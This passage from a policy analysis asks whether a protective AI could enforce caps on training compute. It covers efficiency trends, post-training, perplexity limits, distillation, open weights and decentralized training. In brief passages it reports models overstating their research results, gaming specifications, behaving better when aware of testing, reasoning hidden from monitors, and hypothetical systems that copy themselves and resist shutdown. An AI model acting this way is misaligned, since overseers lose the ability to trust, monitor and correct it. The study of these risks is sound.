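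Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher distinguishes catching up with an existing model from progress at the frontier. Catching up can be faster because developers know that the goal is possible and can train on the stronger model's output. Ho notes that researchers usually don't count the compute that produced the stronger model, so they may record a large efficiency gain when one developer is benefiting from another's training run.

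Catch-up rates may therefore overestimate how fast a rival's compute needs would fall under a protective AI. If the AI prevents everyone else from training a dangerous model, nobody has such a model to copy, unless they can learn from the protective AI itself. But Hernandez and Brown suggest that efficiency may often improve faster before a capability first appears than afterward. Nobody can measure that earlier progress directly, because there is no previous model with the capability to compare with.

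### Falling prices

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Using that number as g would be a mistake, because it measures what people pay to run a model, which also falls when chips get cheaper, companies cut their profit margins or engineers find better ways to run models.

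Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. When they looked only at open models, to reduce the effect of competition, and adjusted for cheaper hardware, the remaining gain was about a factor of 3 a year. That figure describes the efficiency of running models, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

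### How long a cap would last

As a hypothetical example, suppose a dangerous rival takes 10^27 FLOP to train today and the cap is 10^26. Dividing the first number by the second shows that efficiency has to improve tenfold before the rival fits under the cap. The time this takes is

*t = log(C0 / cap) / log(g)*

The table gives the result for three values of g. It also shows when training the rival would fit under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and when it would need no more than the 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP that 16 unmonitored H100s can perform in a year.

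| Yearly gain (g) | Years until it fits under 10^26 FLOP | Years until it fits under 10^24 FLOP | Years until a year on 16 H100s is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The last column gives the date when the developer could start, so the finished model would appear a year later.

Lowering the cap gains little time. A tenfold cut, which might bring ten times as many developers under control, adds 2.1 years at g = 3, one year at g = 10 and less than seven months at g = 60. The same calculation shows the effect of misjudging the danger level. A cap of 10^26 FLOP lasts twice as long as the table shows if the rival really takes 10^28 FLOP, but has already failed if it takes 10^26.

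At any of these rates, the protective AI would have to lower the cap repeatedly to keep the same margin of safety. At g = 10, the cap would have to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 in two years. The AI would then have to stop projects that use hundreds of chips for a month, where at first it had to stop only those that use tens of thousands.

The formula also rests on two doubtful assumptions: that the compute needed to train a model with given abilities can fall indefinitely, and that each year's gains multiply those of the year before.

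### Gains that depend on scale

The main reason to expect a slower decline comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They tried to identify which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models with one improvement removed at a time, and measured how much more compute each model needed to perform equally well.

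Most of the improvements tested saved less than half the compute each. Multiplying their separate gains would give a 21.7-fold gain in compute efficiency, but together they gave only a 7.9-fold gain because some overlapped. Including published estimates for untested improvements, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, almost 300 times smaller than the gain to be explained.

They then compared two designs at several sizes. The LSTM is an older kind of network that processes text one piece at a time, and the Transformer, introduced in 2017, underlies today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. According to Ho's summary, the Transformer needed about a sixth of the LSTM's compute at 10^15 FLOP and about 1/26 at 3 × 10^16.

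Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to about 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023. At that scale, the switch to the Transformer would account for a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and the amount of data, which also matters more in large runs, contributed a further factor of 3.7. Combined with other improvements, the total gain was about 3,360-fold, much closer to 22,000.

If this is right, much of the seemingly steady progress in algorithms came from a few inventions that helped more as companies built larger models. A developer limited to small training runs would have gained far less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over the period, less than hardware did.

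*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, applies this to compute caps. It reports that algorithmic efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 (about 3.5-fold a year) with compute growing as it actually did, but only 155-fold (about 1.9-fold a year) with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of the smaller gain came from the Transformer, so progress at fixed compute would be even slower without another invention of that importance.

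In the hypothetical example, lowering the yearly gain g from 3 to 1.9 would make the 10^26 FLOP cap last 3.6 years instead of 2.1, and a year on 16 H100s would be enough after about 13 years instead of 7.6. The second delay is easier to believe, because a secret project with 16 chips wouldn't get most of the benefit of methods that work best at large scale, whereas a developer working just below the cap would, since it could still run experiments far larger than those of 2023. The finding therefore supports a low cap, or a lower estimate of the danger from small hidden clusters, more than it supports a cap near today's frontier.

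Forethought concludes that a hard limit on training runs would be more effective than people had thought, and that banning research would be less necessary. A cap may also make new methods harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method that works very well in large runs may seem to help little in small ones, or even make results worse, so researchers who cannot run large experiments may discard it.

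The experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and Ho objects that applying the results at 10^23 FLOP means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might have narrowed the gap. In an appendix to their own study, Ho and colleagues also tested whether efficiency gains grew with scale and found the effect negligible. That study used results from many developers who differed in other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence on this point, but they cover a much smaller range of compute.

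Better data may follow a different pattern. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that recent models are good largely because companies have chosen or created training data for the tasks people care about. He suggests that Llama 2, a 2023 model, probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008 than the newer Qwen3 does, but nobody wants to test for that knowledge. Ho finds the argument fairly persuasive. He notes that models improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than methods that need larger runs do. Sam McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic's compute is consistent with this.

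Small developers could benefit from better data too. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering out poor data helps small training runs but becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. If such gains are common, a cap would not slow them much. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning, by contrast, probably works better at large scale, though nobody has measured this well.

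*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises a more basic problem. It contrasts two simple models of AI progress:

*capability = algorithm quality × compute*

*capability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and compute) × compute*

Better algorithms always help in the first model, but in the second they stop helping once their quality exceeds the available compute, so a cap would eventually halt progress. The past results of Gundlach and colleagues look more like the second model. But the paper points out that researchers may have invented methods for large runs because companies were building ever larger models. If a cap made large runs illegal, the same researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well in small ones. The slow progress of small models up to 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen under a cap.

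### The human brain as a comparison

The formula has no lower limit, but there must be some minimum amount of compute needed to train a dangerous model. Nobody knows that minimum, so people often estimate it from the human brain, the one system known to have general intelligence.

Joe Carlsmith made the most thorough estimate of the brain's computing power in a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of his methods starts with the brain's roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. Each synapse passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If imitating the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the whole brain does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

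Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to do what the brain does. That is about the full speed of one H100. He thought it unlikely that the task would take more than 10^21 FLOP per second.

A 30-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP per second, the brain has done the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOP in that time, the level at which Scher and colleagues would set their ban. The range from the synapse method puts a lifetime's learning between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. If that is the danger level, a cap of 10^24 could be anywhere from a hundred times too high to a hundred times lower than necessary.

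In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. He expects it to come from a different kind of AI, based on a fairly simple learning method that nobody has discovered yet. He argues that the human brain shows such a method exists. He expects training to need very little compute, and he thinks very little further research would turn a seemingly unimportant system into a superintelligence. A small group might then build one before anyone else noticed.

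A discovery of this kind would lower the compute a rival needs suddenly rather than steadily each year. In the hypothetical example, the requirement might stay at 10^27 FLOP for years and then drop to 10^24 or less within months. The protective AI would have no trend to follow when deciding how fast to lower the cap, and a cap on the largest runs would not restrict the project.

The brain is weaker evidence of what AI developers will achieve than these numbers might suggest. Evolution shaped it over hundreds of millions of years, so people don't start from nothing. In a 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that evolution used around 10^41 FLOP. Hardly anyone thinks developers would have to repeat all that computation, and the human genome is too small to store much detailed knowledge. But the genome may contain a learning method that engineers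 would take decades to find.

A rival AI only as capable as one adult might not be dangerous, because an ordinary person is no match for a protective AI. Scale may also matter. Forethought observes that the human brain is largely a scaled-up version of other primates' brains, yet people can do many things that no other primate can.

A learning method better than the brain's might need less than the 10^24 FLOP estimated for a human lifetime. The brain has to grow from a single cell, fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. A data center has none of these constraints, so there is no good reason to treat the human figure as a minimum. Once one AI has learned a skill, its developer can also copy it without training each copy separately.

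Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the central estimate for a person. The two kinds of learning are hard to compare, because the model knows far more facts than anyone could learn, but people learn many things from far fewer examples. Still, the comparison shows that AI could become dangerous at a compute level well below today's frontier, so a protective AI should not assume it can infer that level from the compute used to train current models.

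### AI that improves its own training

Human researchers made almost all the algorithmic improvements used to estimate g. If AI systems take over this research, g could rise sharply, and the protective AI would have less time to lower its cap.

AI companies already use their models for much of this work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol did the post-training from fairly vague instructions by OpenAI. Anthropic says Claude can handle incremental work between major changes of approach, with people making fewer than a tenth of the decisions about direction.

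Finding a new method seems to be harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's best effort achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results. Two newer models did better but already knew about the technique, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

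This is one technique, and a model that fails to rediscover it could still be good at finding others. But a broader test also gave weak results. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that in November 2026, five models given 12 hours and access to H100s fell below the target on 25 machine-learning research tasks.

AI has made more progress on narrow problems with a clear score, such as a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted settings, for example by shortening the training schedule, while Claude Fable introduced new ideas and set the record. Some of Fable's changes saved time by using the chips more efficiently without reducing the number of operations, so they would not help a developer get under a compute cap. Still, the difference between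 successive models suggests that the failures in Owen and Bye's test may not last.

Whether automation would cause runaway progress depends partly on what Ho calls the returns to software research, r. Doubling the total research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is greater than 1, progress accelerates because better AI does more research, which improves AI faster than the remaining problems get harder. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

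Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Ho says many of them assume a threefold yearly gain, so they would be higher if the true gain is tenfold. But they also attribute to researchers some progress that came from larger training runs, which makes them too high. Studying the question made Ho think runaway software improvement is less likely, mainly because he expects a compute shortage to hold it back.

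There may be other limits. Phil Trammell argues, in a report summarized in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even millions of virtual researchers could be slowed by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that some research may need data from real-world experiments, and that other obstacles may appear only when they start to hold up progress.

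Ho still gives about a 15% chance that algorithms will improve by five orders of magnitude in a year once AI research is automated. In the hypothetical example, that would mean g = 100,000. Training the rival would then take less compute than the 10^26 cap in under three months, and no more than 16 H100s could supply in a year in under nine months. An agreement that took 30 days to approve each reduction would soon fall behind.

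A cap on training runs would do little to stop automated researchers from working, because it doesn't restrict inference. They would still need compute for experiments, but they could run many of those below the cap.

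## Capability gained without a large training run

Besides using better pretraining methods, a developer can get a more capable model under the cap by training an existing model further, giving it more computation for each problem, or using it to train a smaller one. If someone has published the weights of a strong model, the developer can start from those without first training a model of its own.

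### Further training of an existing model

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both build on a pretraining run that may have happened years earlier at another company. Reinforcement learning teaches a model slowly. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a model in pretraining can learn at most about 16 bits from each token, or about 11 once it knows how common each token is. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from a grade on each attempt. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, even if the attempt ran to 10,000 tokens, while pretraining on 10,000 tokens of text could provide up to 110,000 bits.

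Even so, a modest amount of reinforcement learning can change a model a great deal, because the model already has most of the knowledge it needs. DeepSeek reported that turning its base model V3 into R1 took about 147,000 hours on H800 chips, which compute as fast as H100s. At 50% utilization, that is about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6% of R1's total. Eight hundred H100s could finish it in eight days. This training would exceed the limit of 10^23 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose for post-training, but a cap of 10^26 FLOP would not affect it.

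Figures Kaplan published in December 2026 show how much models can improve while their pretraining stays about the same. The table gives them as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
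| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text and in different units, so loss can be compared only between models from the same company. Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss hardly changed but the score rose by 22 points. For comparison, the score rose by 4.7 points between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in 2026.

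Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, though OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during that time, which may distort the comparison. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best capability scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning.

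These figures don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because o1 and o3 also reason at length before they answer. A compute cap can count post-training, unlike a limit on pretraining loss. But McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, so the amount of post-training that companies do now often fits under a cap of that size.

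Kaplan expects this to continue. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if nothing restrained its research. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. An enforcer could limit a company's total compute instead of its largest run, but that would restrict the ordinary research a narrow cap is meant to allow.

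### Perplexity as a yardstick

Some researchers want to limit what pretraining achieves rather than how many operations it takes. Perplexity, whose logarithm is the pretraining loss, measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mostly harness that intelligence. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. In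 *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki's example of a milestone, which is a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' written reasoning.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 in November. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the company's loss had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, falling from 0.732 to 0.7 would take about two and a half months.

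A perplexity limit would correct one weakness of a compute cap, which is that a better algorithm can produce a stronger pretrained model with the same number of operations. The stronger model has lower perplexity.

Kaplan replied on December 4 with three objections, the first being that perplexity doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. A limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities "but not an upper bound".

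Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would remain under such a limit. He fitted the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the open-weight frontier as a whole. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the pattern held for all developers, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. It might do less, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways to make their models more capable.

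Kaplan also objected that developers could easily make their perplexity look worse. For example, they could change how the size of the adjustments shrinks toward the end of training, without much effect on the finished model. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so this would cost a company almost nothing. But the company could only get a worse score on tests of the finished model by selling a worse product or lying.

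Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining might make models less safe by pushing companies to apply very heavy reinforcement learning to smaller ones. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Kaplan cited an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time. Their misalignment scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. He called the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most aware that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

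OpenAI's opposite worry is that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepted this but thought the AI systems monitoring them would improve too.

Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add capability tests after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would give a better picture of a finished model. But a developer can measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, while most of Kaplan's tests require a model that already exists, which is too late for an enforcer trying to prevent a dangerous one.

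The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assessed a simple version of Pachocki's idea, under which nobody would train a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judged that this would do some good, but less than other ways of slowing AI. As a deliberately silly example of cheating, they described a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual training objective was cheating or legitimate research.

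Larsen and colleagues also worried about what they call an overhang. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms, but the limit would prevent companies from using them in full. If someone stole those algorithms or violated the limit, capabilities could jump. A compute cap that doesn't restrict research has the same problem, so the protective AI would face a violator who could draw on years of unused improvements.

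They also think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently. That AI could then probably build smarter ones without breaking the perplexity limit. If they are right, a protective AI that started enforcing a cap today would be too late to block the pretraining a rival needs, and would have to control what people did with the models they already had.

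### More computation at inference

Developers can spend more compute running a model without adding to its training compute. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens of working before it answers. Developers can also have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best result, or divide a job among many copies.

If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

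*1 − (1 − p)^k*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and above 99% after 500. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, 500 attempts of 10,000 tokens each take 10^18 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that in about two minutes at 50% utilization, or 20 minutes at a more realistic 5%.

Repeated attempts work best where success is easy to recognize. Someone looking for a security flaw can test each attempt on a copy of the software. Someone designing a pathogen would need laboratory work to tell a good design from a bad one, and a rival that attacks the protective AI and fails may not get another chance. Repetition also achieves nothing if the model has no chance of success on any attempt.

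*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. These numbers are illustrative, but if they held for a dangerous ability, the cap would have to be 100 times lower to block it.

Ansari notes that the main legal thresholds don't cover inference, and Aguirre's proposed inference cap would affect only the very largest systems. Monitoring at the companies that sell access to models is more promising, because those companies can see what customers ask for. Of 20 mechanisms Ansari studied for monitoring or controlling inference, 15 rely on technology that major providers already use. None would be adequate against a technically advanced government running the model on its own computers.

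### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers to many questions. The weaker model doesn't have to find by trial and error what the stronger one has already learned.

In 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult American high-school mathematics contest. When DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a Qwen model of the same size, that model solved only 47%. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, the fine-tuning took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or just over two days on 16 H100s. Even the strictest proposed threshold would not catch a run that small.

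Counting the teacher model's compute as well would catch a dangerous distilled model, along with many harmless ones. The company that runs the teacher could instead look for customers collecting training data, as American companies already try to do. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

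That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which is not unusual for a busy customer, so individual accounts would have been hard to spot. The total is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used in its own experiment. But the accusation doesn't establish how much the Chinese models gained, because these companies also do substantial research of their own and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how useful the answers were.

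Unlike a commercial model, a protective AI has no customers, so it can avoid giving the public answers that anyone could use to train an imitation. But it cannot withhold the answers of models that companies legally sell below the cap. A developer could train a new model on answers from the best of these, then use reinforcement learning to surpass it.

### Open weights

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and use, fine-tune or enlarge the model, even if they have spent no compute on training. In principle, a cap could cover this by counting all the compute used to train each model, including later training by others, but nobody can monitor every computer on which a downloaded copy might be trained further.

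Open-weight models are already large and capable. The ones Ivanov studied ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and he had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it didn't fit on his machine. The biggest models are too large for home computers, but their size is little obstacle to a company or a university.

Publishing the weights also takes away the protections a company can provide while it runs the model itself. Ansari points out that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards trained into a model, and that a provider's monitoring doesn't cover copies running elsewhere. The developer can't recall those copies if the model later turns out to be dangerous.

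### Copies and deletion

The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett. That fits on an ordinary portable drive, and a connection of 100 megabits per second can send it to another country in less than a day, even if the model took tens of thousands of chips and several months to train.

Running a model with a terabyte of weights takes little hardware. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them can hold the weights with 280 gigabytes to spare. Scher and colleagues would let people keep exactly that much computing power without monitoring. Barnett says that if a dangerous model existed, the rules would have to cover even small clusters that could run it.

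Deleting a dangerous model would not restore the situation before it was trained. Training normally spreads many copies of the weights over different chips, and developers save snapshots along the way. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone might extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, and the developer is in the best position to do so. An honest developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem".

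A compute cap therefore works only until a dangerous model exists. Suppose the cap is 10^26 FLOP and a company legally trains a dangerous model with 9 × 10^25. As soon as the protective AI finds out, it can lower the cap to 10^25 to stop the next company from doing the same. The first model would still exist, so the protective AI would then have to watch for people running that model. Barnett would at a minimum monitor the developer's inference and keep the developer under surveillance in case the weights leaked. He warns that they may have leaked before the surveillance began.

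The protective AI would also have to know about models that companies keep to themselves. Kaplan's figures include three that Anthropic had not released. The strongest scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. If the protective AI tested only public models, it would miss the ones most likely to be dangerous.

The protective AI's own weights may be the most dangerous of all. Anyone who stole them could try to fine-tune a copy to serve other goals, and would have a rival of nearly equal ability without a large training run. The cap does not protect against this, so keeping the weights secure matters as much as finding illegal clusters.

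### Whether dangerous inference needs a large cluster

Barnett raises a possible reply. If a model becomes dangerous only when it does an enormous amount of inference, it may need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring. The protective AI could then ignore small clusters even after weights leaked.

A rough calculation shows where this might hold. A model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token needs about 10^11 FLOP to produce one. At 10% utilization, 16 H100s could produce about 16,000 tokens per second, enough to run roughly 300 copies at 50 tokens per second each. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could run about two million copies.

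Some dangers do depend on the number of copies. A rival trying to outdo the AI industry's research, or to fight a protective AI that has far more computing power, would be much stronger with two million copies than with 300. In those cases the rival would need a large cluster, which would be visible.

Other dangers depend more on how capable the model is than on how many copies are running. If a model can design a pathogen or find a way into a power grid, 300 copies running continuously may be enough. Barnett himself thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster.

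Large amounts of inference can also be spread across many sites. Copies of a model working on separate attempts hardly need to communicate, so 100 hidden clusters of 16 chips each could together run 30,000 copies. That number will grow as developers find more efficient ways to run models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated that efficiency triples each year. If that continues for three years, 16 chips will do work that now takes about 430.

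A model that can act on its own might not stay on the hardware where it started. Barnett describes systems that could obtain more computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt when people tried to shut them down. He cites a RAND report that considered electromagnetic pulses and a global internet shutdown as ways to stop such a system, and says even these might fail.

A large cluster running inference is also weaker evidence of dangerous activity than one running training. Many large clusters legally serve millions of customers, and from outside, a dangerous model answering questions looks much like a harmless one. The protective AI would have to verify that each site ran only approved models, or examine the work itself for signs of weapons development or AI research. Either would involve it in people's everyday use of AI, well beyond the few training runs it was supposed to control.

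## Training spread across many small sites

Copies of a finished model can run at separate sites with little communication between them. Training is harder to spread out because chips that train a model together normally exchange data at every step. Developers therefore do most large training runs in big data centers, which an enforcer can find. Newer methods need far less communication, so one run could use several smaller sites. The run would need at least as much compute as before, and all of it would count toward a cap, but it might be harder to notice.

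### Why ordinary training needs fast links

To save time, developers train many copies of a model at once. The chips running each copy process a different part of the data and calculate how the model's parameters should change. The chips then average these changes and apply the result to every copy, so every copy starts the next step with identical parameters. No copy can continue until the slowest has finished. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, chips in an ordinary run update one another several times a second.

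Data centers have special high-speed networks for sharing the changes to a model after each training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long training would take over home internet connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits per second. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, sending and receiving one full set of changes at 32 bits per parameter would take about eight days. The model took about 235,000 training steps, so the whole run would last about 5,000 years.

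### Training with fewer exchanges

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. In outline:

1. Every site starts with the same model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for many steps, sometimes as many as 500.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved from the starting point.
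4. The sites average these changes and use the average to update the shared model.
5. Every site takes the updated model and starts again.

The update also carries forward some of the direction of earlier rounds, which works much better than plain averaging.

For a model with 100 billion parameters, each exchange is about 200 gigabytes. Ordinary training makes an exchange at every step, so 500 steps would send 100,000 gigabytes, which takes about 28 hours at 1 gigabyte per second. With DiLoCo, the sites could make a single exchange over those 500 steps, and it would take just over three minutes.

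The copies drift apart while they train alone, and this can make the shared model worse. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured this effect in models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, whose copies exchanged changes every 30 steps. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model, but only 1.1% higher for the largest. They then trained 10-billion-parameter models, using settings predicted from the smaller ones. The loss was 0.19% lower than in ordinary training with two copies and 0.29% higher with four.

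Loss falls so slowly with compute that making up even these small differences can take a lot more of it. Epoch AI estimates from the same data that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If the trend continued, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run at one site.

The original method still made every site wait for the slowest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Each group of chips trains at its own pace and sends its changes, one piece of the model at a time, to a central computer. That computer combines whatever has arrived and leaves out any group that has failed or fallen behind. In tests on models with up to 9 billion parameters, the results matched those of ordinary training. Groups using different generations of Google's chips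 could work on the same model, and extra groups could join for part of the run.

Google wants to spread training across sites mainly because chips often fail. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, the new method kept them doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can continue without its failed chips.

The company has also tried the method over long distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary training.

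Those links are slower than the limit of 1 gigabyte (8 gigabits) per second that the US Commerce Department once considered for connections between groups of chips. That limit would not have stopped Google's 12-billion-parameter run, but it might slow the training of a much larger model, since the data in each exchange grow with the number of parameters. Nobody has published a test of these methods on models as large as today's best, but the results of Charles and colleagues suggest that the loss of quality shrinks as models grow.

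### One owner or many volunteers

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of training that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates a run across several distant sites, whereas in decentralized training a community contributes the computers and nobody is in central control.

Large AI companies already train single models across multiple data centers. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the companies haven't said how far apart the data centers were. One reason is the amount of electricity large training runs need. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, although it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt data centers first.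 Lockwood's *multicluster training* quotes Microsoft's Mark Russinovich, who called training across data centers "inevitable" at the scale models are reaching.

A protective AI would have little trouble finding a dozen sites of that size, because each would be enormous. It would have to add up their compute, which its monitoring should allow if the owner has registered the clusters.

Decentralized projects are much smaller, and their founders usually want to give more people a say in AI. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million in total. The researchers worry that no one could shut down a network that had no central control. So far, no training network is fully decentralized, because either copies of the model synchronize through one server or an organization assigns the work and monitors the machines.

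A single owner training a rival AI is a greater concern than a volunteer project. A government or rich company can buy chips in quantity, keep the project secret and decide what the model is for. A volunteer project has to advertise for participants, and anyone who joins, including agents of the protective AI, can see what it is doing. Volunteers who want their model to be public are also unlikely to be planning a surprise attack. But they could train a model that someone else downloads and turns into a rival, and by then stopping the project wouldn't help.

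### The largest runs over the internet

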